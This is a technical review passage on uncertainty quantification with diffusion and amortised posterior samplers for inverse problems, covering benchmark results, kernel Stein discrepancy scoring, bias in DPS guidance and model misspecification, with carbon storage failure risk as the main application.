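Solvers with similar designs can differ greatly on the same task. FunDPS had the best score on carbon storage, while Fun-DDPS averaged 1.03. FunDPS learns the rock and the gas saturation together in one diffusion model, whereas Fun-DDPS learns only the rock and uses a separate surrogate for the gas. The score of Fun-DDPS also varied widely between cases, with a standard deviation of 1.79. Since errors cannot be negative, a few very bad cases must account for much of the average. An operator cannot tell from the average whether the site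 at hand is one of them.

ES-MDA scored best on light transport by all five metrics, in about six seconds, but did badly elsewhere. Its poor score on the Poisson task is surprising because the forward model is linear and the sources are close to Gaussian, which should suit a Kalman method. A likely cause is the assumed measurement error, which Yao and colleagues set to 100 times the spread of the readings across the prior ensemble, so the update would have made almost no use of the data.

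An ensemble can estimate the posterior mean well and still get the spread wrong. On light transport, MC dropout had a slightly lower error in the mean than FunDPS (0.155 against 0.161), but its error in the standard deviation was three times as large and its samples were visibly too smooth.

Maps of individual cases show the direction of the errors, which the scores do not. Yao and colleagues found that FunDPS and DDIS both mostly underestimated the standard deviation on the Poisson and Darcy tasks. On the Poisson task, both also pulled the highest and lowest source values in the posterior mean towards zero. If a failure depended on a peak value, the two errors together would usually lower the estimated risk.

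### Tuning for accuracy can spoil the spread

Yao and colleagues also scored each solver by the average error of its samples against a single reference field. Plotting this error against the distribution metrics, across solvers and tasks, often gave a V shape. When the error was large, the samples also matched the posterior poorly. But among samples with small errors, those closer to the reference field matched the posterior less well because they had lost some of their variety. Some of the V shape could come from differences in task difficulty, since the plot pools the tasks.

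An experiment on guidance strength avoids that problem by changing only one setting of one solver. A guided sampler multiplies the gradient of the mismatch by a guidance weight. For Gaussian noise, Bayes' rule implies that this weight should be proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Yao and colleagues ran FunDPS on the Poisson task with weights from 0 to 1,000 at six noise levels. The best weight generally rose as the noise fell, but it also depended on the metric. The standard deviation was often most accurate at a much smaller weight than the mean was, and the best weights for the other metrics fell in between.

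Strong guidance fits the readings closely but tends to make the ensemble too narrow. If guidance is weak, the ensemble stays varied but its mean reflects too little of the data. Tuning the weight for the most accurate reconstruction would therefore tend to produce an overconfident ensemble. The main comparison may also have this problem. It lists a weight of 1,600 for FunDPS on the Poisson task, which is beyond the range of the experiment. If the weights in the comparison and the experiment are on the same scale, tuning may explain part of the 0.59 in the table.

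Training on a wider range of examples also improved accuracy but made the distribution of samples worse. Yao and colleagues trained three versions of the Fun-DDPS prior for the Poisson task, using sources with a single smoothness, a narrow range of smoothness and a wide range. The surrogate always covered the wide range, so only the prior changed.

| Training range of the prior | Error against one field | Error in mean | Error in standard deviation | MMD |
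|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smoothness | 0.418 | 0.155 | 0.324 | 0.267 |
| Narrow | 0.342 | 0.149 | 0.315 | 0.288 |
| Wide | 0.296 | 0.146 | 0.372 | 0.373 |

Changing the prior from one smoothness to the wide range cut the error against a single field by 29% but raised the MMD by 40%. With the wide prior, the samples also violated the physical equation more often, and their estimated smoothness was too low. A broader prior is harder to learn, and reconstruction error alone would not have shown that the samples got worse.

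### How reliable the references are

Yao and colleagues built a second, independent reference for each task and scored the same outputs against both to see how much the choice of 100 reference fields matters. The scores differed by less than 8%, except for the spectral error, where the largest difference was 13%, so chance in the choice of fields does not explain the large gaps between solvers. But both references rest on the same assumptions and could share a bias that this comparison would not detect.

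The references are probably too wide. The paper's main text weights each field by its total squared mismatch, as Gaussian noise requires, but the appendix uses the squared mismatch averaged over the sensors, the same lenient rule that Ju and colleagues applied. With 128 sensors, averaging has the same effect as assuming that the noise is $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11, times larger than stated. The two references agree closely, which suggests that the paper used the average. If it had used the total, one or two of the 100 fields would usually have carried nearly all the weight, and two independent references would have differed widely.

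A sampler with the correct spread for the stated noise would look too narrow beside such a reference, so the finding that FunDPS and DDIS understate variance is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it first appears. This problem affects the guidance experiment less, because the gap between the best weight for the mean and the best weight for the spread does not depend on the reference having exactly the right width.

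For the carbon storage task, a surrogate screened the candidate fields, so any errors in its physics are built into the standard used to judge the solvers.

### Scoring samples by the slope of the posterior

For large images, even a loose reference may take too much computing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) avoids the need for one by using the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), presented in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016). The KSD requires only the solver's samples and the gradient of the log posterior, which does not involve the intractable denominator in Bayes' rule.

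With one unknown, let $s(x)$ be the derivative of $\log p(x \mid y)$. For any smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)f(x) + f'(x)\big] = \int \frac{d}{dx}\big[p(x \mid y)f(x)\big]\,dx = 0$$

when $x$ follows the posterior. If the samples come from another distribution, some choice of $f$ gives an average other than zero. Take the posterior $N(1, 1/2)$, for which $s(x) = -2(x-1)$, and let $f(x) = x-1$. The quantity to average is $1 - 2(x-1)^2$. A correct sampler has a variance of 0.5 and gives 0, while an overconfident one with a variance of 0.01 gives 0.98.

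The KSD is the largest such average over a whole family of functions. A kernel $k(x,x')$, which measures how close two samples are, defines the family and turns the search into a sum over pairs:

$$\mathrm{KSD}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} u(x_i,x_j),$$

$$u(x,x') = s(x)s(x')k + s(x)\frac{\partial k}{\partial x'} + s(x')\frac{\partial k}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial^2 k}{\partial x\,\partial x'}.$$

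For images, Qiu and colleagues add the gradient of the likelihood to a diffusion network's estimate of the gradient of the prior. They also divide the KSD by the square root of the number of pixels.

The score was applied to 50 samples from each of several guided solvers. One task was to reconstruct a chest scan from X-rays taken at 60 angles.

| Solver | Image quality (PSNR) | KSD score |
|---|---|---|
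| RED-Diff | 37.75 dB | 140 |
| DAPS | 35.15 dB | 49 |
| DPS | 34.4 dB | 14,778 |
| PnPDM | 32.11 dB | 757 |
| DiffPIR | 23.18 dB | 16,292 |

DAPS and DPS differ by less than 1 dB in image quality but by a factor of 300 in KSD. With only 20 angles, DPS produced the best images, at 31.5 dB against 31.3 dB for RED-Diff, but its KSD was 26 times higher. Image quality therefore does not determine KSD, though it is less clear whether KSD measures the accuracy of the spread.

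### What a low score can hide

The likelihood gradient contains the misfit to the readings divided by $\sigma^2$. When Qiu and colleagues cut the noise tenfold in the 20-angle task, the image quality of DPS stayed at 31.5 dB but its score rose from 2,212 to 221,240. A nearly unchanged misfit would produce this hundredfold rise. The very large differences between solvers' scores may therefore come mostly from how closely their samples fit the X-ray data, but much of the uncertainty is in features that the data barely constrain.

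With few samples, an ensemble with no spread can score better than exact posterior samples. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the kernel is $k = (1 + (x-x')^2)^{-1/2}$, the type Qiu and colleagues use. For $N$ exact posterior samples, the average of $\mathrm{KSD}^2$ is $(10{,}000 + 1)/N$, so 50 samples typically have a KSD of about 14. If all 50 samples sit exactly at the posterior mean, every log-posterior gradient is zero and the KSD is 1. It would take more than about 10,000 exact samples to score lower than that.

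A similar reversal occurred in one of the study's own tests, a problem with 16 unknowns and an exact posterior. The exact samples scored 1.31, while seven of the 11 solver configurations scored between 0.50 and 1.19. Qiu and colleagues attribute such results to finite samples and advise using the score only to compare solvers within one task. Solver rankings also changed between tasks. In another version of the small problem, DPS scored 0.74 and RED-Diff 1.57, the reverse of their order on the chest scans.

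Even with more samples, the KSD with this type of kernel can miss an error in the variance. *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (Kanagawa, Barp and colleagues, 2022) constructs a sequence of ensembles in which a single sample moves ever further away as its weight shrinks. The KSD falls to zero, but the variance stays wrong. This matters for failure estimates because they depend on rare, extreme samples like this one. The same paper proposes a modified kernel that detects the error.

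The gradient also carries little information about the relative probability of well-separated groups of fields. Suppose a share $w$ of the posterior consists of fields with a leaking channel, distributed as $p_2$, and no plausible field lies between these and the rest. Near the leaking fields,

$$\log p(x \mid y) \approx \log w + \log p_2(x),$$

and taking the gradient removes $\log w$. A sampler that generated leaks 0.1% of the time would then score almost the same as one that generated them 10% of the time. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes this blindness in methods that learn a distribution from its gradients, and *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) demonstrates it for mixtures of two separate groups. Kanagawa and colleagues show that their improved kernel does eventually detect such errors, but may need a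 very large sample.

### Comparing failure probabilities directly

Neither PosteriorBench nor the KSD study computes a failure probability. PosteriorBench's 100 reference fields per case would be too few to measure a risk of about 1%.

The carbon storage task could support a better test because its rejection sampling accepted about 26,000 fields per case before they were reduced to 100. Researchers could simulate a planned injection in all 26,000 and count how many produce fractures. A risk of 1% would mean about 260 failures, enough to estimate the reference value to within about 0.06 percentage points. Researchers could then compare that value with the failure rate in a large ensemble from each solver. The test would need the strict acceptance rule, which would leave far fewer than 26,000 fields unless the candidate pool also grew.

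Extending this to real sites would be difficult. The three-dimensional grid that Gahlot, Orozco and Herrmann used for monitoring has 2.1 million cells, 128 times as many as the largest fields in PosteriorBench. Each candidate takes longer to simulate on a finer grid, though rejection sampling does not necessarily need more of them. Every extra well or survey that narrows the posterior also lowers the share of candidates that are accepted.

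## How approximations inside the sampler distort the spread

The guided samplers in PosteriorBench often matched the posterior's mean better than its spread. One possible cause is the guidance step. At every step, a guided sampler needs the probability of the real readings given a field that is still partly noise, but the forward model gives that probability only for a clean field.

Many clean fields $x$ could lie behind a half-denoised field $x_i$, so the likelihood is an average over all of them:

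$$p(y \mid x_i) = \int p(y \mid x)\,p(x \mid x_i)\,dx.$$

Evaluating the first factor takes one run of the forward model. To draw fields from the second, $p(x \mid x_i)$, the sampler would have to run the rest of the generation process many times at every step.

### The DPS shortcut

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and co-authors published in 2023, replaces the unknown clean field with its average. The network already supplies that average, because its noise estimate $\epsilon_\phi$ is an average too. Write $\bar\alpha = a_i^2$ for the signal share, which falls from almost 1 for a clean field to almost 0 for pure noise. Then

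$$m(x_i) = \frac{x_i - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;\epsilon_\phi(x_i,i)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}, \qquad p(y \mid x_i) \approx p\big(y \mid x = m(x_i)\big).$$

This approximation removes the integral, so the forward model runs only once per step. The guided sampler of Ju and colleagues uses the same approximation when it computes the mismatch for its estimate of the clean field. But the approximation ignores the uncertainty around the average, even though a half-denoised field leaves much of the clean field undetermined.

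Suppose an unknown has prior $N(0,1)$ and is measured directly with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. At a signal share of 0.1, the clean value given the noisy sample $x_i$ has mean $0.316\,x_i$ and variance 0.9. Measurement noise adds 0.01, so the correct likelihood is Gaussian with variance 0.91. DPS uses the same mean but a variance of only 0.01. Because the pull towards the data is inversely proportional to this variance, it is 91 times too strong before any tuning.

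The factor is $1 + (1-\bar\alpha)/\sigma^2$, which falls from 91 at a signal share of 0.1 to 11 at 0.9 and 2 at 0.99, so no constant correction can cancel it. Dividing the pull by 91 would make it right at a share of 0.1 but about 45 times too weak at 0.99.

### What reaches the finished ensemble

For this Gaussian example, the effect on the samples has an exact formula. Let $w$ be a weight that multiplies the pull, with $w=1$ for plain DPS, and let the steps be very small. The variance $V$ of the samples then changes with the signal share as

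$$\frac{dV}{d\bar\alpha} = \frac{1}{\bar\alpha} - V\left(\frac{1}{\bar\alpha} + \frac{2w}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where fresh noise adds the first term and the pull contributes the last. Solving this, and the matching equation for the mean, gives

$$\text{mean} = \frac{y}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}\left(1-e^{-w\bar\alpha/\sigma^2}\right), \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{2w\bar\alpha}\left(1-e^{-2w\bar\alpha/\sigma^2}\right).$$

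When the reading is $y=1$ and the signal share is 0.1, the DPS samples centre on 3.16 with a standard deviation of 0.22, when they should centre on 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.95. A trained network has seen few examples as far out as 3.16, and Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) that its output there may be unpredictable.

With an exact network, the mean recovers to 1.00 by the end, close to the correct 0.99, but the final standard deviation is 0.071 instead of 0.0995. The spread is therefore 29% too narrow, which would make a true risk of 1% appear to be about 0.05%.

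Setting $w$ to about 0.5 would correct the spread in this case, but the right weight depends on the noise. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 1 and $y=2$, plain DPS gives a mean of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.66 instead of 1 and 0.71. The spread there needs a weight of 0.80 and the mean a weight of 0.69. Sensors measure some features of a real field precisely and barely constrain others, so a single weight will usually be wrong for some of them. (The guidance experiment in PosteriorBench also found different best weights for the mean and the spread.)

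Chung and co-authors replace the factor $1/\sigma^2$ in the formula with $\zeta/\lVert y - A(m)\rVert$, where $\zeta$ is a constant that the user tunes. The sensor noise level then no longer appears in the guidance, even though it largely determines how wide the correct posterior is.

### Checking every step against a known answer

Burns and Fridovich-Keil wanted to see where in the process such samplers go wrong, which requires the correct distribution at every noise level. Their method replaces the prior with $N$ fields $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ drawn from it. The correct distribution of half-denoised fields is then approximately

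$$p(x_i \mid y) \approx \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\, N\big(x_i;\ \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x^{(n)},\ 1-\bar\alpha\big), \qquad w_n \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert y - A(x^{(n)})\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each prior field is weighted by how well it fits the readings and blurred by the noise at that step. This works for any forward model. The error shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ at a fixed noise level but grows towards the end of generation, when the blur disappears and only the original fields remain. As with rejection sampling, precise data on a large field would leave few of the $N$ fields with significant weight.

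All the tests had a single unknown and used the exact gradient of the prior instead of a trained network, so any errors came from the sampling method. Besides two versions of DPS, the study tested two methods that replace $p(x \mid x_i)$ with a Gaussian, one by Song and co-authors and one by Boys and co-authors. The Gaussian keeps some of the spread that DPS discards. With the covariance that Boys and co-authors use, it gives the correct 0.91 exactly in the example above. But with this approximation, the integral has a simple solution only if the forward model is linear and the noise is Gaussian, and the result is exact only if the prior is Gaussian too.

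When the prior had several separate peaks, the Gaussian methods produced some samples at peaks that contradicted the reading, even though the forward models in these tests were linear and the readings were precise enough to leave a posterior with only one peak. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to an overestimated spread midway through sampling, which lets some samples drift to places where the prior dominates.

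A prior with only two possible values shows why such samples do not return. Let $x$ be −2 or 2 with equal probability, and let the reading be 2 with a noise standard deviation of 0.3, so $x$ is almost certainly 2. The table gives the pull towards the data as a multiple of the correct pull.

| Probability of −2, given the half-denoised value | Gaussian approximation | DPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | 44 |
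| 99% | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

If $C$ is the variance of the clean value given $x_i$, these multiples are $C/(C+\sigma^2)$ for the Gaussian and $C/\sigma^2$ for DPS. Once a sample is close to −2, $C$ is almost zero and both pulls are weak, so the sample stays at a value that the reading rules out. DPS pulls so hard at the start that few samples get there. This is consistent with DPS's results on the linear tests, where it usually found the right solution but had the wrong spread during sampling, and sometimes at the end.

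### Lost solutions

DPS did worse with nonlinear forward models, which the Gaussian methods cannot handle. In one test, the unknown had five possible values and the sensor measured its square. Given a reading of 1.09, −0.7 and 1.3 each have a probability of about 49%, and 0.3 has about 2%. Plain DPS found only one of the two likely values. The tuned version gave −0.7 too little weight and 0.3 too much at every setting of $\zeta$ from 0.01 to 0.49. In another test, where 2.5 was almost certainly the right answer, plain DPS rarely produced it, and the tuned version stopped producing it once $\zeta$ passed about 0.13.

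A third test had a Gaussian prior and a cubic forward model, with two main solutions and a minor one. Bayes' rule gives the minor solution a probability of about 1%. Plain DPS missed it, and no setting of $\zeta$ recovered it without also generating false values between the two main solutions.

If only the minor solution led to failure, the correct failure probability would be about 1%, but an ensemble without it would give an estimate of zero however many samples it contained. This could happen in carbon storage if most plausible fields hold the gas and a small separate group contains a leaking channel. The usual tests would probably not detect the loss. If a sampler dropped a solution with 1% probability in every simulated case, the coverage of its 95% intervals would fall by about one percentage point, which is less than the standard error of 1.5 points in a test with 200 cases.

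An invented solution that contradicts the readings is easier to catch, because running the forward model on the finished sample reveals the mismatch. But discarding such samples does not correct the weights of the others. The check also does not catch values that fit the reading but are improbable under the prior. DPS generated too many of these when the forward model was a sine wave.

One-dimensional tests show that these distortions can occur even with a perfect prior network, but not how often they occur in fields with thousands of unknowns.

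### Ambiguity from the physics and uncertainty from estimation

Some features of a field have no effect on the sensors, and a sampler can fill them in only from the prior. Guo, Deng and Grover (2026), in *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models*, developed a way to test that part of the posterior separately. For a linear forward model, they split the field into a part $u$ that determines the noise-free readings and a part $v$ that leaves them unchanged. Since the readings depend only on $u$,

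$$p(u, v \mid y) = p(u \mid y)\,p(v \mid u),$$

and the uncertainty about $v$ has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v \mid y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(v \mid u)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid u]\big).$$

The first term is ambiguity inherent in the physics and the prior. The second comes from not knowing $u$ exactly, and it shrinks with better measurements.

Suppose a sensor measures the sum $u$ of the values in two independent cells, whose prior variances are 3 and 1, and let $v$ be their difference. If $u$ is known exactly, $v$ still has a variance of 3. Sensor noise with a variance of 1 raises this to 3.2. A sampler that gives $v$ a variance below 3 would therefore be overconfident even with a perfect sensor.

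Guo and colleagues trained one network to estimate $u$ from the readings and another to generate $v$ from $u$. During testing they gave the second network the true $u$, so that errors in the first could not affect the result. They then ranked the true $v$ among the generated samples, once by overall size and once by how concentrated it was in its largest component.

A diffusion model trained on 100,000 examples did well on a Gaussian problem with 64 unseen components and a known answer. Its variances averaged 98.5% of the correct values, and its rank histograms were nearly flat. Inferring simulated brain activity was much harder. The task was to estimate activity at 4,699 points on the brain's surface from 60 electrodes on the scalp. The true activity consisted of one to three small patches.

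Guo and colleagues combined the same first network with two different generators for $v$, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns a short list of random numbers into a field. The reconstructions were almost equally accurate, with correlations to the truth of 0.698 and 0.693. But the diffusion model's samples of $v$ were too large overall, while the VAE's were too small and had very little variance anywhere in the brain. Both generators produced activity that was more spread out than the true patches.

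The diffusion model's variance map looked reasonable, with more uncertainty in deep regions that electrodes barely detect. The error showed up only in the ranks. The method needs known true fields and a linear forward model. A reservoir simulator is nonlinear, so the carbon storage problem has no such exact split between what the wells detect and what they miss.

### Samplers that avoid the shortcut

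Some guided samplers do without the DPS approximation, at the price of more computation. The one by Chang and colleagues uses the average clean field given both the half-denoised field and the readings, which determines the correct posterior gradient exactly. To estimate it, the sampler draws from a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - \sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,x\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha)} - \frac{\lVert y - A(x)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

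It does so with Langevin dynamics, a random walk that drifts towards higher probability, and averages the end points of several walks. When little noise remains, the first term in the exponent keeps $x$ close to $x_i$, so the distribution has one peak and the walks settle quickly. With more noise they could get stuck near one solution, as MCMC can. The sampler therefore starts at a moderate noise level instead of pure noise, and uses another round of Langevin dynamics to find its starting points.

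Chang and colleagues prove that the samples converge to the posterior as the walks become longer and more numerous and the prior network becomes more accurate. The proof requires a starting noise level that suits both rounds of walks. Such a level exists if $2bV^2 < 1$, where $V$ measures the width of the prior's tails and $b$ measures how strongly the log posterior curves upwards between peaks.

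This condition barely allows for several peaks. In a posterior made of two equal Gaussians, their centers must be less than about 2.24 standard deviations apart, and below 2 they merge into a single peak. The sampler may still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee would not cover a leaking-channel solution that is well separated from the rest.

The computation can be heavy. With 100 generation steps, 20 walks per step and 50 moves per walk, one sample would take 100,000 network evaluations and as many gradients of the forward model. The number of walks in the proof also grows in proportion to

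$$\kappa = \frac{\max_x p(y \mid x)}{\int p(y \mid x)\,p(x)\,dx},$$

which is roughly the number of prior draws that rejection sampling needs for each field it keeps. That number was about 77 for the carbon storage data under the lenient rule and 700,000 for the earlier example with ten readings. Since this is an upper bound, fewer walks may be enough in practice.

In tests on blurred photographs of faces, the method beat DPS by 2 dB on two linear tasks and by 7.5 dB on a nonlinear one. On the nonlinear task, the method started so close to pure noise that the theory would apply only if the posterior had essentially one peak. The main experiments map the spread of 24 samples per image but do not test coverage, so they are stronger evidence that the reconstructions are accurate than that the spread is.

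*Solving Inverse Problems via Diffusion-Based Priors* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) instead runs many samples together, each with a weight. The method guides each sample by the mismatch of the noisy field itself, and the weights correct for the difference from the true likelihood. When a few samples hold most of the weight, the method copies the heavy ones and drops the light ones. The failure probability is then the share of the total weight held by samples that fail. If one of 100 samples holds half the weight and the others share the rest equally, the ensemble is equivalent to only about four independent samples.

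Their first theorem bounds the total variation distance from the posterior, which is the largest error in the probability of any event, so it applies directly to failure probabilities. If the prior network's gradient has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ and the starting distribution is exact, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. If we ignore the constant, a bound of one percentage point would require $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.0001. The analysis leaves out the error from taking finite steps.

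A second part of the theory, which covers finite numbers of samples, assumes that the weights change at a bounded rate. Gaussian noise generally violates this assumption unless the field's values are limited, because the squared mismatch can grow without bound. To save computation on large problems, Chen and colleagues suggest using fewer samples, skipping the copying step and returning only the sample with the highest weight. This can produce a good reconstruction, but a single sample isn't enough to estimate a failure probability.

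### How amortised samplers go wrong

An amortised sampler learns from pairs of fields and readings, so it never needs $p(y \mid x_i)$. Its errors come mainly from training, and it would reproduce the posterior exactly if it had unlimited training pairs, a sufficiently flexible network and accurate sampling steps.

Too few training examples can make the spread too small. Each set of training readings comes with a single field, so a network that fitted its training data perfectly would return that same field every time for those readings, with no spread. To produce a useful spread, the network must treat similar readings alike. If it effectively pools $k$ examples with nearly the same readings, the variance among them averages $(k-1)/k$ of the correct value, which is half for two examples and 90% for ten.

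Training examples with similar readings are scarce when there are many sensors. Sorting 12 readings into "high" and "low" gives 4,096 combinations, so the 5,000 examples used to train PIS would supply about one for each if the readings were independent. Real readings are correlated and networks can use regularities in the physics, so the shortage is less severe than that. More simulations would reduce it further but would not remove the error in DPS.

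Networks also tend to produce smooth outputs. For example, the brain-activity samples were more diffuse than the true patches, although the study did not test whether more training data would sharpen them. In rock, the same smoothing could blur a thin permeable channel into its surroundings, and the simulated gas would then spread out instead of escaping.

A generator can also collapse, meaning it largely ignores its random input and returns nearly the same field each time. The low variance of the VAE's samples is consistent with collapse. In a VAE, the cause is often the training loss, which penalises the network for passing information through its random numbers. If the penalty outweighs the gain in accuracy, the network reaches a lower loss by outputting an average. Its reconstructions can still score well, as they did in the brain study, even though its ensemble leaves out most of the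 possible fields.

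## When the prior or the physical model is wrong

Even a sampler with none of these faults can give misleading results if the assumed prior does not match the real rock or the forward model does not match the real physics. Statisticians call this model misspecification.

Tests on simulated cases cannot detect a wrong prior or physical model, because the test cases rest on the same assumptions as the training examples. The tests use no readings from the real site, so the score would be the same whatever rock lay underground. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a low error on simulated examples held back from training only confirms that a network does well on data from the assumed simulator.

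### A perfect sampler with the wrong prior

The model in the Gaussian example assumes prior and noise variances of 1. Suppose that real fields vary more, with variance 4. A perfect sampler returns $N(y/2, 1/2)$, so its 95% interval extends 1.39 either side of $y/2$. In simulated tests, this interval contains the truth 95% of the time. At real sites, the error of the mean is

$$x - \frac{y}{2} = \frac{x - \text{noise}}{2}, \qquad \text{with variance } \frac{4+1}{4} = 1.25.$$

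The standard deviation of the error is therefore 1.12. The interval extends only 1.24 of these standard deviations on each side, so it contains the truth about 78% of the time.

The failure probability can be further off. If failure means $x > 2$ and the measurement is 3, the sampler's estimate of the risk is 24%. The correct posterior for the real fields is $N(0.8y,\ 0.8)$, which gives 67%. Over many sites, its estimates would average 6.5%, but 16% of the sites would fail.

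Extra measurements reduce the harm from a wrong prior but can increase the harm from a wrong forward model. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals after repeated readings of the same $x$. In the middle column, only the prior variance is wrong. In the last column, the prior is right, but the forward model omits a +0.5 offset in every sensor's readings.

| Number of readings | Coverage with the wrong prior | Coverage with biased sensors |
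|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 94% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% |

With 100 readings from the biased sensors, the samples cluster tightly around a value about 0.5 too high. More generally, Kelly and colleagues describe how, as data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the parameters whose predictions are statistically closest to the real data, which may not be the true parameters.

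### How much gas a seismic signal implies

Carbon storage has an error of this kind built into its monitoring. A seismic survey responds to the stiffness of the fluid in the pores, so estimating the amount of gas requires a rock-physics model that relates the two. The relation depends on how gas and water mix at scales too small to image. Gas that spreads evenly through the water softens the fluid sharply even at low concentrations, while gas that gathers in patches softens it more gradually. The Brie model covers the range between these with a single exponent $e$:

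$$K = K_{\text{gas}} + (K_{\text{water}} - K_{\text{gas}})(1-S)^e,$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the mixed fluid and $S$ the gas saturation. An exponent of 1 describes patchy mixing, and higher values approach uniform mixing. If the true exponent is 4, a saturation of 20% removes 59% of the stiffness difference between water and gas. An analyst who assumed an exponent of 9 would put the saturation at 9%, and one who assumed 1 would put it at 59%.

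Gahlot and Herrmann (2025), in *Enhancing robustness of Digital Shadow for CO2 Storage Monitoring*, tested how an ensemble changes when the rock-physics model is wrong. They trained an amortised sampler to infer the gas plume from seismic images of a simulated North Sea site. The posterior mean was close to the true plume when the test image came from the rock-physics model used in training, but both the error and the spread increased when it came from a different model.

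Converting each of 128 flow simulations into seismic images with ten different exponents broadened the training set to 1,280 pairs. In the mismatched case, both the error and the spread were lower with this set than with the narrow one.

The evidence consists of maps for one synthetic site, with no coverage test, and Gahlot and Herrmann limit their conclusion to the Brie family. The 1,280 pairs contain only 128 different plumes. The spread rose along with the error, which is encouraging, but an operator could not rely on this as a warning. In the Gaussian example, the spread stays the same however implausible the measurement is under the prior.

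Two months later, Gahlot, Erdinc and Herrmann (2025), in *Sensitivity-Aware Rock Physics Enhanced Digital Shadow for Underground-Energy Storage Monitoring*, pointed out that training on many exponents makes the ensemble an average over all of them. This widens the spread and makes it unclear whether the spread comes from noise, permeability or rock physics. They therefore gave the network the exponent as an extra input, using six exponents and 768 training pairs. The operator can then estimate the plume for a particular exponent without retraining. In a test where the true exponent was 4, using 9 instead produced a larger error and spread.

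If the exponent is unknown, the failure count should still use the averaged ensemble, with each exponent weighted by its probability. The separate ensembles show how much the risk depends on the exponent. If the risk were 0.2% with an exponent of 4 and 5% with an exponent of 9, the average with equal weights would be 2.6%, and measuring the exponent could matter more to the decision than anything else the operator might do.

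Gahlot and colleagues also simulated seismic data with various exponents, and the mismatch with the observed data was smallest at the true value of 4. Finding the exponent this way would be harder at a real site, where the plume is also unknown. A saturation of 20% with an exponent of 4 gives the same fluid stiffness as 9% with an exponent of 9, so an error in the plume can compensate for an error in the exponent.

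### Forward models with uncertain settings

A guided sampler can include this kind of doubt in its likelihood, without retraining the prior. Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, treat the uncertain settings of the forward model as random, with a known mean and covariance $\Sigma_\psi$, and average the likelihood over them. To make this fast, they assume that small changes in the settings change the predicted readings in proportion. The noise covariance $\Sigma_e$ then becomes

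$$S(x) = \Sigma_e + J(x)\,\Sigma_\psi\,J(x)^\top,$$

where $J(x)$ gives the change in each predicted reading per unit change in each setting, for the candidate field $x$.

Suppose two sensors both measure a value of 5, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, and share an uncertain gain, a factor that multiplies both readings and has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The gain can easily explain both readings being 0.5 too high, so the sampler should hardly change the field in that case, but the gain cannot explain one reading being 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low. Including the gain raises the variance of the sum of the readings from 0.02 to 1.02 and leaves the variance of their difference at 0.02. Assuming more independent noise on each sensor instead would discount both patterns equally.

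Shangguan and Goyal added this likelihood to existing samplers on six imaging problems. In one test on 16 photographs with uncertain motion blur, a sampler that assumed the average blur reached 17.9 dB. The best setting of plain noise inflation raised this to 23.4 dB, and the new likelihood raised it to 26.6 dB. The continuous ranked probability score, a proper scoring rule, also improved in all 12 main comparisons, though by less than 1% for magnetic resonance scans. An improvement can come from a better mean as well as a better spread, so these scores do not establish correct coverage.

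The method needs a reasonable description of what is uncertain. Its gains persisted when the assumed mean or covariance scale of the blur was off by up to about 20%, but Shangguan and Goyal did not test blurs from a different population. The straight-line approximation could also fail when the settings vary widely, as they do in rock physics. For example, at a saturation of 20%, extending the approximation from a Brie exponent of 5 to 10 would predict a mixture softer than pure gas.

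### The price of a broader prior

Engineers can guard against unexpected rock by assuming a wider prior. The next table shows the effect in the Gaussian example. The last column applies to a location that no sensor reaches, where the posterior equals the prior.

| Assumed variance | Posterior standard deviation | Coverage if real variance is 1 | Coverage if real variance is 4 | Stated risk of $x > 2$ with no data |
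|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 95% | 78% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 97% | 95% | 16% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 95% | 95% | 42% |

A prior that is too wide does little harm to coverage here, and it widens the posterior only modestly when there is a reading nearby. Without data, however, it raises the stated risk so much that an operator might never be able to approve an injection.

Learned priors tend to be too narrow, because many generators can only produce fields that resemble their training examples. Roy, Zhao and Curtis (2026) demonstrated this in *Escaping Geological Generative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Travel Time Tomography* by inferring wave speeds from the travel times of waves between pairs of stations. They trained a generator only on handwritten sevens, then tested it on a true wave-speed map that looked like the letter Z. Restricting the solution to the generator's outputs gave a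 wrong answer with low uncertainty. A uniform prior avoided this false confidence, but the resulting map was too blurry to show the Z.

The remedy keeps the generator as a guide but lets the field depart from its output by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\tau$. This recovered the Z with less uncertainty than the uniform prior. It also did better on two maps with geological structures. One of these maps came from the program that had produced the training examples, and even there the restricted solution was overconfident in places.

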